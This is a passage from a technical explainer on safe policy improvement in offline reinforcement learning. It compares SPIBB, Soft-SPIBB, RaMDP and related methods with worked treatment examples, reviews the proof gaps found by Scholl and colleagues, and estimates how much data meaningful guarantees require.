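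The penalty is very large because it is calculated as if any error in the model could reduce the return by as much as the largest possible return. Laroche and colleagues calculated that in one of their test problems, where the total reward is at most 1, the penalty would be about 100/√n for an action with n records. They replaced it with κ/√n and chose κ by trial and error. The best value was 0.003, more than 30,000 times smaller than the theory requires, so the proof no longer applied.

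### Baseline bootstrapping

The method that Laroche and colleagues proposed in 2019, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), doesn't search for a worst-case model at all. It copies the human's probability for every action with too few records and optimises the rest. (This has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap of the previous section.) The user chooses a count threshold N∧, and the method takes five steps:

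1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. If an action appears fewer than N∧ times in a state, freeze its probability there at the human's value, π_b(a|s).
3. Starting with the human's policy, calculate the value of each action in the estimated model. This is the expected return from taking the action and following the current policy afterwards.
4. In each state, give all the probability that is not frozen to the unfrozen action with the highest value.
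5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

In this example, a state appears 200 times in the records, and doctors choose among four treatments with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The records match these probabilities exactly, and N∧ is 20. The estimated values are invented.

| Treatment | Doctors' probability | Records | Estimated value | Basic RL | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
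| A | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.15 | 30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.05 |

Treatment D looks best, but it has only ten records. Basic RL would give D to everyone, whereas SPIBB keeps D's probability at 0.05 and gives the other 0.95 to B, the best of the well-recorded treatments.

Now suppose that the ten patients who received D were lucky and its true value is only 0.2. If the other estimates are correct, the doctors' expected performance is 0.5×0.5 + 0.3×0.6 + 0.15×0.4 + 0.05×0.2 = 0.50, SPIBB's is 0.95×0.6 + 0.05×0.2 = 0.58, and Basic RL's is 0.2. SPIBB's gain over the doctors is 0.08 for any value of D. Both policies give D to 5% of patients, so an error about D changes their performances equally, as the uncertain second stage did in the earlier example.

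The method has to repeat steps 3 and 4 because the value of a treatment depends on what happens later. Suppose many patients who receive A move to a state where the first round improved their care. In the second round, the value of A might rise from 0.50 to 0.65, and the 0.95 would then move from B to A. The frozen probabilities never change, because the counts stay the same. Laroche and colleagues prove that the process ends with the policy that performs best in the estimated model among all those that keep the frozen probabilities.

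SPIBB becomes Basic RL when N∧ is zero, because nothing is frozen, and copies the doctors when N∧ is larger than every count. For values in between, the policy in a state can change only after at least two actions there have reached the threshold. With N∧ = 20, treatment B reaches it after about 67 visits to the state, and only then can the method shift patients between A and B. It can't raise the probability of D until the state has appeared about 400 times, so it may take a long time to adopt a good treatment that doctors rarely use, and it will never adopt one they never use.

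### A variant that can drop rare actions

Freezing also preserves rare actions that look bad. If the ten records of D had given an estimated value of 0.2, SPIBB would still give D to 5% of patients. Laroche and colleagues therefore tested a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. With an estimate of 0.2, the variant drops D and gives B to everyone, which raises performance from 0.58 to 0.60 if the estimates are right. With the original estimate of 0.90, it makes the same choices as SPIBB, including giving D to 5% of patients.

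The variant has no safety proof because it drops actions based on the sparse records that SPIBB avoids relying on. Suppose A, B and C are each worth 0.5 and D is truly worth 1, but bad luck among ten patients puts D's estimated value at 0.2. The doctors average 0.525, while the variant drops D and averages 0.5. SPIBB keeps D and matches the doctors.

The variant nevertheless did better than SPIBB in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that a reasonably good baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the actions it rarely takes tend to be poor. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They collected the records with a random policy but still used the original baseline for copying, so an action could have few records even if the baseline often chose it. SPIBB then did slightly better than the variant.

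### What the theorem guarantees

SPIBB satisfies the definition of safe policy improvement with failure probability δ and slack

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N∧) × ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

where V_max is an upper limit on the size of the return and M̂ is the estimated model. The main text of the 2019 paper prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof has it inside, as do Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*.

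The first part of ζ allows for errors in the model, and the part in brackets is the new policy's estimated gain. If the estimated gain exceeds the allowance for error, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. Raising N∧ reduces the allowance for error but makes the policy copy the human on more actions, which leaves less room for a gain.

Without freezing, a bound of this kind depends on the rarest action in the data, so a single action with only two records can make the bound useless. Freezing stops rare actions from affecting the allowance for error, which depends instead on N∧, a number the user chooses.

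The proof builds on the idea that model errors matter only where the two policies differ. Errors on frozen actions cancel exactly in a problem with one decision, as they did for treatment D, but they may not when there are several decisions, because the new policy can lead more patients into a state where doctors sometimes use a rare treatment. To handle this, Laroche and colleagues group each well-recorded action with any frozen actions that follow it, up to the next free choice, and treat the group as one step.

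Within a group, both policies choose the frozen actions with the same probabilities as the doctors. Because the doctors also produced the data, the records show what happens after each well-recorded action when rare treatments follow it as often as they do in practice. Each group starts with an action that has at least N∧ records. The error bound therefore applies to the whole group, although it would not apply to the rare actions separately.

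Let ε be the square root in the formula. An error of at most ε in each step changes a policy's performance by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ), because the errors add up over an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. This limit applies to both the new policy and the baseline, so the estimated gain can be too high by at most 4εV_max/(1 − γ). ζ is this amount minus the estimated gain. The error bound grows only in proportion to the effective horizon for a fixed V_max, while importance weights can grow exponentially.

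The allowance for error is very large in practice. In the 25-state test problem described below, returns lie between 0 and 1, but with N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05 the first part of ζ is about 128. This bound is *vacuous* because every possible policy satisfies it. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) proved tighter bounds for the same algorithm, and a later section calculates how large N∧ would have to be. The theorem also requires few enough states that visits to each one can be counted. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note that existing guarantees largely concern such problems, although Laroche and colleagues also built a version for neural networks.

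In practice, users set N∧ by hand, according to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. Galesloot and colleagues, for example, used 3 and 7. With such small thresholds, the support for SPIBB comes from experiments rather than from the theorem.

### Tests on a small grid

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares, where a program starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.1. Rewards lose 5% of their value per step, so faster routes earn more. The baseline's performance was 0.4, compared with a best possible 0.6.

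They generated 100,000 datasets of each size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, and ran every method on each one. They reported each method's mean performance and its *1%-CVaR*, the mean over the worst 1% of runs. If a hundred hospitals each ran the method on their own records, the 1%-CVaR would be roughly the expected result for the one that did worst. It measures how badly a method does when things go wrong, which the guarantee does not cover.

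On average, Basic RL beat the baseline but stayed well below the best possible performance, and its worst runs were sometimes very poor even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in thousands of trajectories, and Basic RL sometimes built its policy around a lucky result from one of them.

SPIBB's worst runs fell slightly below the baseline only with the smallest datasets and a low N∧, while the variant's stayed above it. With N∧ = 20, both methods were more cautious but still came close to the best possible performance on large datasets.

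RaMDP matched the variant's mean performance, but only with κ = 0.003. At 0.004 or more, its policies avoided the area near the goal, where there were few records. At 0.002 or less, it behaved like Basic RL. Even at the best setting, its worst runs on small datasets performed far below the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a method that maximises a policy's performance in the worst-case model, without comparing that performance with the baseline's. It did worse than Basic RL. Its policies never went to the goal and stayed in the middle of the grid, where plentiful records showed that the reward was certain to be zero. The full method includes a safety check that keeps the baseline when a new policy fails, but the researchers left it out because it rejected every policy. SPIBB avoids this problem because it copies the baseline where records are sparse, and this baseline reaches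 the goal.

### How fair was the comparison with the held-out test?

The held-out test of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe on the grid, but its mean performance stayed well below the best possible. Laroche and colleagues used the version with Student's t-test, tried values of δ from 0.1 to 1, and reported the results for δ = 0.9, which gave the best compromise between mean performance and safety. That setting allows the method to return a policy worse than the baseline up to 90% of the time, so the guarantee is almost meaningless. With δ = 0.05, the method would have changed the policy less often.

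Thomas and colleagues test only one candidate policy. Laroche and colleagues also changed this step by scoring eleven mixtures of the learned policy and the baseline on the test records and returning the one with the highest lower bound, which brings back the multiple-comparisons problem. SPIBB therefore beat a loosened version of the held-out test, with both methods using settings chosen for their results. The comparison doesn't show which method finds more improvements at the same level of guaranteed safety.

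### When the baseline is poor

The second set of experiments used randomly generated models with four actions in each state. The models had 50 states according to the main text and 25 according to the appendix. Laroche and colleagues varied the quality of the baseline with a number η, where 0 would be as good as choosing at random and 1 would be optimal. They rescaled performance so that the baseline scored 0 and the best policy scored 1.

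With a very good baseline (η = 0.9), the variant had the highest mean, followed by RaMDP, SPIBB and Basic RL. Only SPIBB and the variant counted as safe in the worst 1% of runs. The researchers did not require every score to be above zero, since the theorem allows some slack. They considered even a score of −0.5 a good performance; at η = 0.9, it means losing only 5% of the distance between random and optimal performance.

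With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), the ranking changed, and Basic RL and RaMDP had the best means and were also the safest. SPIBB and the variant were too cautious on small datasets, where copying the baseline preserved mistakes that Basic RL would correct, and they caught up only on larger ones. A nearly random baseline is easy to beat, so even a badly chosen policy is often an improvement. It also tries all actions fairly often, so fewer actions have only one or two misleading records.

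SPIBB is therefore most useful when the human already makes good decisions, and a hospital that wants to use it should have some evidence that its doctors do. Galesloot and colleagues object that SPIBB also assumes the baseline is safe. If doctors occasionally give a dangerous treatment, and the records contain too few cases to judge it, SPIBB's policy will choose that treatment just as often as the doctors did.

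The proof requires records produced by the baseline, but both SPIBB methods still did better than their competitors in the grid experiment with randomly collected records. They were not completely safe when there were 20 or fewer trajectories and N∧ was 10 or less. Basic RL was safe with 100 or more trajectories, because a random policy soon gives every action more than a few records.

### Later tests

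*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* tested SPIBB with much higher thresholds of 200 and 1,000, using 1,024 random seeds per problem. In three of the five problems, some runs still fell below the baseline, though never by more than ζ. The paper also tested a version that pools the records of actions known to share probabilities. In a machine, for example, the same part may fail equally often in several configurations. Pooling helps more actions reach the threshold, but a misleading estimate then affects every action in the pool. With pooling, the worst runs fell further below the baseline. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses.

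Scholl and colleagues compared SPIBB with a wider range of methods. They divide safe policy improvement methods into those that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, and those that restrict which policies the program may choose, such as SPIBB. R-MIN, which they also tested, counts records and applies a threshold as SPIBB does, but it gives every action with too few records the worst possible value. The new policy therefore avoids such actions even if doctors have good reasons to use them, whereas SPIBB uses them as often as the doctors do.

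The tests covered random models and a problem called Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. The researchers ran each method 10,000 times with its best setting. Methods that lower values generally performed best on average, especially with large datasets. Methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. In the random models, a method that estimates the variance of each action's value (DUIPI) overtook them as the datasets grew, but it did poorly in Wet Chicken.

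RaMDP was also harder to tune. Its best κ was 0.05 in the random models and 2 in Wet Chicken, partly because the rewards in Wet Chicken are larger. SPIBB's best N∧ was 10 in the random models and 7 in Wet Chicken. N∧ is a count, so its meaning doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, which helps a hospital that has no simulator for testing settings.

SPIBB and its variant did worst among the methods that restrict the policy. The better methods replace the fixed threshold with a limit that tightens gradually as records become scarcer, an idea introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019).

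## Allowing small changes everywhere: a failed proof and its repair

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB can give a treatment with 20 records to everyone or to no one, but it has to give a treatment with 19 records exactly as often as the doctors did. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replaced this cutoff with a budget in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, can change the probability of any action a little, but changes to actions with few records use up the budget faster. It did better than SPIBB in their experiments, and they presented it as provably safe. Scholl's master's thesis, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2021), showed that the proof relies on an assumption that fails even in very simple problems.

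### A budget for change

In every state s, the new policy π has to satisfy

Σ_a e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

The user chooses the budget ε, and e(s,a) measures the uncertainty about action a. A budget of zero forces the program to copy the doctors, while a very large one turns the method into Basic RL. One way to measure the uncertainty is

e(s,a) = √( (2 / n(s,a)) × ln( 2|S||A| / δ ) ).

This bounds how far an action's estimated value is likely to be from its true value, as a multiple of the largest possible return. It is smaller than the previous section's error bound because it covers a single value rather than a set of transition probabilities.

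The table covers the four treatments from the previous section for a problem with 25 states, δ = 0.05 and a budget of 0.2.

| Treatment | Doctors' probability | Records | Estimated value | Uncertainty | SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

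Moving patients from one treatment to another uses budget for both treatments. Moving a share m from C to D uses m × (0.74 + 1.29), so the budget allows moving about 10% of patients. This move adds the most estimated performance per unit of budget, at 0.25, compared with 0.16 for moving patients from C to B and 0.11 for moving them from A to B.

SPIBB keeps D's share of patients unchanged and moves 65% of patients to B, which would require a budget of 0.66, more than three times the one Soft-SPIBB has. Soft-SPIBB instead keeps the shares of A and B unchanged and gives D to three times as many patients as the doctors did. If D's true value is again only 0.2, performance drops from the doctors' 0.50 to 0.48, whereas SPIBB's policy achieves 0.58. Soft-SPIBB can still move patients to a treatment that looked good by luck, but the budget limits how many. With a budget of 1.7, it could give D to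 everyone.

Soft-SPIBB has an advantage when all the counts are low. With a tenth of the records, no treatment would reach SPIBB's threshold of 20, and SPIBB would copy the doctors completely. Soft-SPIBB could still move 3% of patients from C to D.

Nadjahi and colleagues solved the budget problem exactly with linear programming and also wrote a faster, approximate version. The approximate version repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of uncertainty. In their tests, the exact version had slightly better mean performance but was slightly less safe, so most later comparisons use the approximate one.

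### Lowering values or limiting policies

Like SPIBB, Soft-SPIBB limits policies, whereas RaMDP lowers the estimated values of uncertain actions. This difference affects how each method's behavior changes with its settings.

Suppose a program subtracts κ/√n from each value in the table and picks the best treatment. It gives D to everyone if κ is below 1.6 and B to everyone if κ is just above 1.6. With a budget, the share of patients who receive D instead grows gradually with ε. Nadjahi and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments on random models with a strong baseline. RaMDP's policies no longer aimed for the goal once κ reached 0.0035, while Soft-SPIBB's results changed smoothly and its best budgets ranged from 0.5 to 2.

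Lowering values can also fail to rule out actions that nobody has tried. Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI, which lowers each value by a multiple of its estimated standard deviation, sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the data. They then restricted the policy as well, setting the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible, and this improved DUIPI's performance considerably.

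A limit on policies also need not depend on the number of records. Delgrange and colleagues require every new probability to stay between 2 − C times and C times the old one, with C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, the share receiving D could rise from 0.05 to at most 0.075, whether D had ten records or ten thousand. That suits their setting, in which the program keeps collecting data and takes many small steps. With a fixed archive, the limit would be needlessly strict for actions with many records.

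### The assumption that fails

Errors about later decisions carry over to the estimated values of earlier ones. Nadjahi and colleagues' main theorem keeps these errors under control by assuming that there is a constant κ below 1/γ (unrelated to RaMDP's κ) such that, for every state-action pair,

Σ_{s′,a′} P(s′|s,a) × π_b(a′|s′) × e(s′,a′) ≤ κ × e(s,a).

The left side is the average uncertainty one step later if the doctors choose the next treatment. Under the assumption, this average is at most κ times the present uncertainty. Errors one step later are also discounted by a factor of γ, so successive steps contribute at most 1, κγ, (κγ)² and so on, times the present uncertainty. Since κγ is below 1, these contributions add up to at most 1/(1 − κγ) times the present uncertainty. If κγ were 1 or more, the sum would have no limit and the proof would give no bound.

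Scholl's counterexample has a starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. If n is 4 and 400 patients pass through the starting state, each end state has about 100 records. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so each end state has about twice the uncertainty of the starting state. In general, the average uncertainty of the end states is at least √n times that of the starting state. An uneven split raises this average, because the states with fewer records gain more uncertainty than the others lose.

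The assumption therefore fails once √n exceeds 1/γ. Two end states are enough for any γ above 0.71. More data doesn't help, because having 40,000 patients makes all the uncertainties ten times smaller but leaves their ratio the same. Real treatment branches this way whenever patients respond differently to the same drug, and each path has fewer records as the paths diverge.

The assumption also fails if patients could reach a state-action pair that is missing from the records, because the pair's uncertainty is infinite. Capping the uncertainty at 2, the largest possible total difference between two sets of probabilities, fixes this case but not the branching one.

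Scholl and colleagues then checked the assumption on the random models that Nadjahi and colleagues had used to test their method. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held for every state-action pair. With a discount factor of 0.6 per hour, a reward ten hours away would count for 0.6% of an immediate one, which is far too little for treating sepsis. The original experiments used a discount factor of 0.95. At that value, at least 30 of the roughly 200 state-action pairs violated the assumption, even with capped uncertainties and 10,000 trajectories, five times the largest dataset in the original tests.

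The counterexample disproves the assumption but doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe, because it contains only one action and so every policy in it performs exactly as well as the doctors' policy. Soft-SPIBB may still be safe in many problems for reasons that the proof doesn't capture. Scholl and three colleagues published the counterexample in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes had already relied on the theorem in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), citing it as a looser safety bound than SPIBB's. Two of them had also co-written the original paper.

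### The repair

Nadjahi and colleagues also proved a theorem that does not need the assumption. It requires the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline in every state, according to the baseline's values in the estimated model. They considered this requirement too restrictive for their main method. Scholl found a gap in this proof as well. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of independent observations, to values calculated from the estimated model, which are not such averages.

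The repaired method, Adv-Soft-SPIBB ("Adv" for "advantageous"), uses values that are. For each action in each state, it averages the returns that patients went on to receive after that action, under the doctors' care. Call this average q̂(s,a). The new policy has to stay within the budget and also satisfy, in every state,

Σ_a q̂(s,a) × π(a|s) ≥ Σ_a q̂(s,a) × π_b(a|s).

The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference in performance between two policies:

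ρ(π) − ρ(π_b) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a q(s,a) × [ π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) ].

Here q(s,a) is the true expected return if a patient in state s receives treatment a and the doctors make all later decisions, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the new policy, with later visits discounted. For each visit, the formula adds the change in expected return from letting the new policy, rather than the doctors, make that one decision.

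Now split q into the estimate q̂ and its error, q − q̂:

- The part with q̂ is never negative, because the new policy has to do at least as well as the doctors' policy in every state under these estimates.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, every error is at most e(s,a) × G_max, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. The budget then limits the loss in each state to εG_max.
- The discounted visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

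Together these give

ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_b) − εG_max / (1 − γ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example with one decision and returns between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.2 allows a loss of up to 0.2, ten times the loss that Soft-SPIBB actually suffered from the lucky treatment.

The assumption about growing uncertainty is unnecessary because q̂ comes directly from what happened to the doctors' patients, so no error passes through the estimated model from one step to the next. However, each change has to look beneficial even if the doctors make every decision after it. The method therefore can't adopt a change that helps only in combination with a later one, unless another change in the same state makes up for it.

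The returns behind each average also have to be independent. Suppose a patient is in the same state and receives the same treatment in two consecutive hours. With γ = 0.99, the return from the first hour is that hour's reward plus 0.99 times the return from the second. The two returns are nearly the same, so counting both would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. A hospital can avoid this by using at most one return per patient for each state-action pair, so that n(s,a) counts patients rather than patient-hours.

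For a process that never ends, Scholl proposes using only returns that are far apart. With γ = 0.95, two returns must be at least 59 steps apart for the later one to have a weight below 5% in the earlier one. Even then they are only approximately independent. Discarding the other returns wastes data, so Scholl recommends it only to users who want the guarantee.

### Good results without a proof

In Nadjahi and colleagues' tests on random models with a very good baseline, Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Even its worst 0.1% of runs fell below the baseline only slightly, and only when that very good baseline was combined with fewer than 20 trajectories. However, the test design favoured methods that departed further from the baseline. After constructing each baseline, the researchers added a second goal that was easier to reach, which made departures more likely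 to improve performance.

Scholl and colleagues kept this change in their random models, but Soft-SPIBB also beat SPIBB on their Wet Chicken problem, which has no added goal. They also tested a heuristic version that uses the budget only for raising probabilities, so it can drop a rare treatment without using any of it. In the table above, it would raise D's share to 0.21 instead of 0.15. In both problems, this version had the best mean and the best 1%-CVaR of all the methods that limit policies, and the original Soft-SPIBB came second. Neither has a valid proof. Adv-Soft-SPIBB came a close third, so its extra requirement reduced performance only slightly.

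The settings in these tests also made the theorems meaningless. On the random models, both the original and the repaired version performed best with ε = 2 and δ = 1. With δ = 1, the bound is guaranteed to hold only with probability at least zero. With γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than 1, yet the repaired theorem allows a loss of 40, or 20 after shifting the rewards to centre returns on zero. The original theorem would have allowed a loss of more than 1,500 even if its assumption had been true. No experimental result could have contradicted such bounds, so the tests could not have exposed the error in the proof. A hospital would need a much smaller budget ε for a meaningful guarantee, which requires far more data.

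SPIBB's own proof does not use the failed assumption, and Scholl and colleagues still count SPIBB as provably safe. The error therefore does not affect later methods that build on SPIBB's hard threshold, such as those in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* and in the work of Galesloot and colleagues.

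## How much data the guarantees need, and what is left of them with neural networks

Scholl and colleagues calculated how much data a meaningful guarantee would need in Wet Chicken, a problem where a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall. With 25 river squares and five possible moves, the problem is tiny compared with treating a patient. Each step earns up to 4 points, so with γ = 0.95 the return lies between 0 and 80.

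### Two million records for one action

SPIBB's formula for the slack ζ also gives the count threshold N∧ that a chosen slack requires. Nobody knows the estimated gain before running the method, so the calculation leaves it out:

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ )

Scholl and colleagues shifted the rewards so that performances centre on zero, which gives V_max = 20, and asked for a slack of 8 with δ = 0.05. The fraction is then 80,000 and the logarithm is 25.8, so N∧ is about 2.07 million. (Their paper prints 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95, and its displayed formula omits the square on V_max. Neither slip affects the conclusion.)

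The baseline in their test took its preferred move 84% of the time and each of the other four moves 4% of the time. SPIBB can't change anything at a square until a second move there reaches the threshold, and for that the square would have to appear about 52 million times. By comparison, the 10,217 hospital stays used to check the vasopressin rule contain at most 1.2 million hourly decisions.

A slack of 8 is also large. The baseline earned 29.5, so the guaranteed return would be only 21.5, while a boat that moves at random earns 20.7 and the best policy earns 43.1. Reducing the slack to 1 would multiply the data requirement by 64, to about 132 million records per action. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 would add only 15%.

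Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20 in their experiments. With a threshold of N∧ = 7, the best setting in Wet Chicken, the bound allows a loss of about 4,300, although no two policies in that problem can differ by more than 40. Unless the estimated gain is large, the bound is vacuous until N∧ reaches about 83,000, which is thousands of times the values people use.

### Certified and actual performance

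Scholl and colleagues therefore left SPIBB out of their test of the bounds. They compared Adv-Soft-SPIBB, the repaired budget method, with DUIPI, which lowers each action's value according to its estimated standard deviation. They chose settings for which each bound should hold in at least 99% of runs, and ran each method 10,000 times. In the table, "worst 1%" is the 1%-CVaR, and "certified" is the performance the bound guarantees. The baseline's performance was 29.5.

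| Steps in the data | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, worst 1% | Same, using variance, worst 1% | Certified for both | DUIPI, worst 1% | Certified for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
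| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With a million steps, even the worst 1% of Adv-Soft-SPIBB's runs beat the baseline by 2.6 on average, yet the certificate only guaranteed a loss of no more than 8. All the bounds held in every run, although they were allowed to fail in 1% of runs. Both results suggest that the bounds are much too loose.

Adv-Soft-SPIBB's certificate stays at 21.5 because it depends on the budget ε, not on the amount of data. With ε = 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8 for any dataset. More data lets the policy change further within the same budget. If the boat visits all squares equally often, the method can move about 0.5% of the probability in a square from the preferred move to another with 5,000 steps of data, and about 7% with a million. Halving the budget raised the certificate to 25.5 but lowered the performance of the worst runs at a million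 steps from 32.1 to 30.9.

The second version of Adv-Soft-SPIBB measures uncertainty with the same kind of inequality that the held-out test uses for capped returns. This inequality accounts for the observed variance, so actions with steady returns need fewer records. At a million steps, this improved the worst runs from 32.1 to 35.4 with the same certificate.

Only DUIPI certified an improvement over the baseline, and it needed 500,000 steps to do so clearly. With up to 50,000 steps, it only removed the baseline's random moves. Unlike the other methods in the table, DUIPI also lacks a strict proof for its bound. It assumes that the uncertainty about each value follows a normal distribution, ignores correlations between the estimates, and approximates how errors spread from one step to another.

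### Splitting outcomes into yes-or-no steps

Much of SPIBB's data requirement comes from the term 2^|S|. An action might lead to any of the 25 squares, and the error bound has to cover all of the about 34 million subsets of those squares. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by treating each outcome as a series of yes-or-no steps.

Suppose that after a treatment 50% of patients improve, 30% remain stable and 20% get worse. This outcome can be split into two steps. The first determines whether the patient improves, with probability 0.5. If the patient doesn't improve, the second determines whether they remain stable, with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The probability of getting worse is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, as before. The extra steps bring no reward, involve no choice and take no time, so every policy performs exactly as it did in the original problem. The records split in the same way.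 If 100 patients received the treatment and 50 improved, the other 50 provide the data for the second step.

Each step has only two outcomes, so the bound no longer needs to cover all subsets of states. The extra steps do add states, at most |S|²|A| in total, but this number appears only inside a logarithm:

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 8|S|²|A|² / δ )

In Wet Chicken, this lowers the threshold from 2.07 million to 1.18 million. The construction is used only in the proof, so a user can run SPIBB unchanged and quote the better bound.

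Wienhöft and colleagues derived a second bound that lowers the threshold further, to about 870,000, by calculating the uncertainty about a yes-or-no probability directly from the beta distribution. This bound starts by treating all values of the unknown probability as equally likely, so its δ expresses uncertainty about the environment, not about which dataset happened to be drawn.

The savings increase with the size of the problem, because the old threshold grows in proportion to the number of states and the new ones only with its logarithm. Wienhöft and colleagues give an example with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1. For 100 states, the formulas give about 100 million records per action for the original bound, 21 million for the first new one and 16 million for the second. The paper puts the first saving at a factor of ten, but its formulas give about five. For 1,000 states,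 the original bound needs about 900 million and the first new one 27 million.

Wienhöft and colleagues call such numbers infeasible in practice, so they tested the reduction in data indirectly. They ran SPIBB with a conventional threshold, calculated the slack under the old theorem, and then ran SPIBB again with the lower thresholds that give the same slack under the new theorems. They repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset size on three problems. On the grid, the second bound let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with about half as much data. On the other two problems, the amount of data needed fell roughly in line with the threshold. The comparison keeps the slack equal, but with thresholds chosen this way, that slack gives only a weak guarantee.

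### Sharing records between actions

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools records instead of changing the threshold. The user labels each transition with a symbol for its unknown probability, which requires knowing which probabilities are equal but not their values. If two state-action pairs have the same set of labels, the method combines their records, both to estimate the probabilities and to compare the count with N∧.

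In one version of the grid, the same slip probability applies to every move in all 25 squares. Records from up to 100 state-action pairs can therefore be pooled into one estimate, so 20 records of each pair provide up to 2,000. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's choice depends only on the player's previous move, so three pools can cover almost all of the 1,321 states. With N∧ = 200, pooling reduced the data needed for an improvement by more than a factor of 100 in both problems.

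A second technique removes actions before looking at any data. For each state, it calculates the return the program could secure even if every chance event had its worst outcome. It then deletes any action that would bring less than this even if every chance event had its best outcome, because no optimal policy uses such an action. This reduced the data requirement by up to a factor of 100 in some problems, but had no effect on the grid, rock-paper-scissors or a third problem. It would probably rarely help in medicine, where patients may recover or die after almost any treatment.

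A more precise version of this technique passes the equations to a general-purpose logic solver. One solver took six hours to determine that it could not delete any actions on the grid, and another had not finished after twelve.

The certificates remained weak even with pooling. In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, so two policies can differ by at most 40 points over 20 rounds. With N∧ = 200 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound on the performance loss, ζ, was 41.36. No run could have exceeded this bound, so the finding that all losses stayed within ζ is no evidence for it. With N∧ = 1,000, the bound was 19.09, which does restrict the loss.

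Pooling also adds an assumption that the original theorem did not need. A hospital that pools the records of two groups of patients assumes that both respond to the treatment with the same probabilities. If they don't, more records will only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong estimate.

### When no state occurs twice

All these methods count how often each state occurs. In the vasopressin study, two patients would hardly ever be in exactly the same state, so almost every count would be 0 or 1, and SPIBB would copy the doctors everywhere.

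Laroche and colleagues' version for such problems, SPIBB-DQN, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action from a description of the state. It replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*, which adds up how similar the recorded cases are to the present one:

pseudo-count of (s,a) = sum of max(0, 1 − distance between s and sᵢ), over all records i in which the action was a

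Three records at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5 contribute 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which add up to a pseudo-count of 1.5. If the pseudo-count is below the threshold N∧, the method keeps the action's probability at its value under the behavior policy, as SPIBB does. The network learns to predict the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state under a policy that follows SPIBB's rule.

Laroche and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter, whose state consists of two coordinates and two velocities. The program chooses among nine combinations of thrust and earns up to 10 points if the helicopter is close to a target corner when it leaves the area. It gets −1 if the helicopter leaves too far from the corner or flies too fast. The baseline was also a neural network, which they had stopped training early and made partly random. They trained each version 300 times on each dataset size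 (10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 recorded steps).

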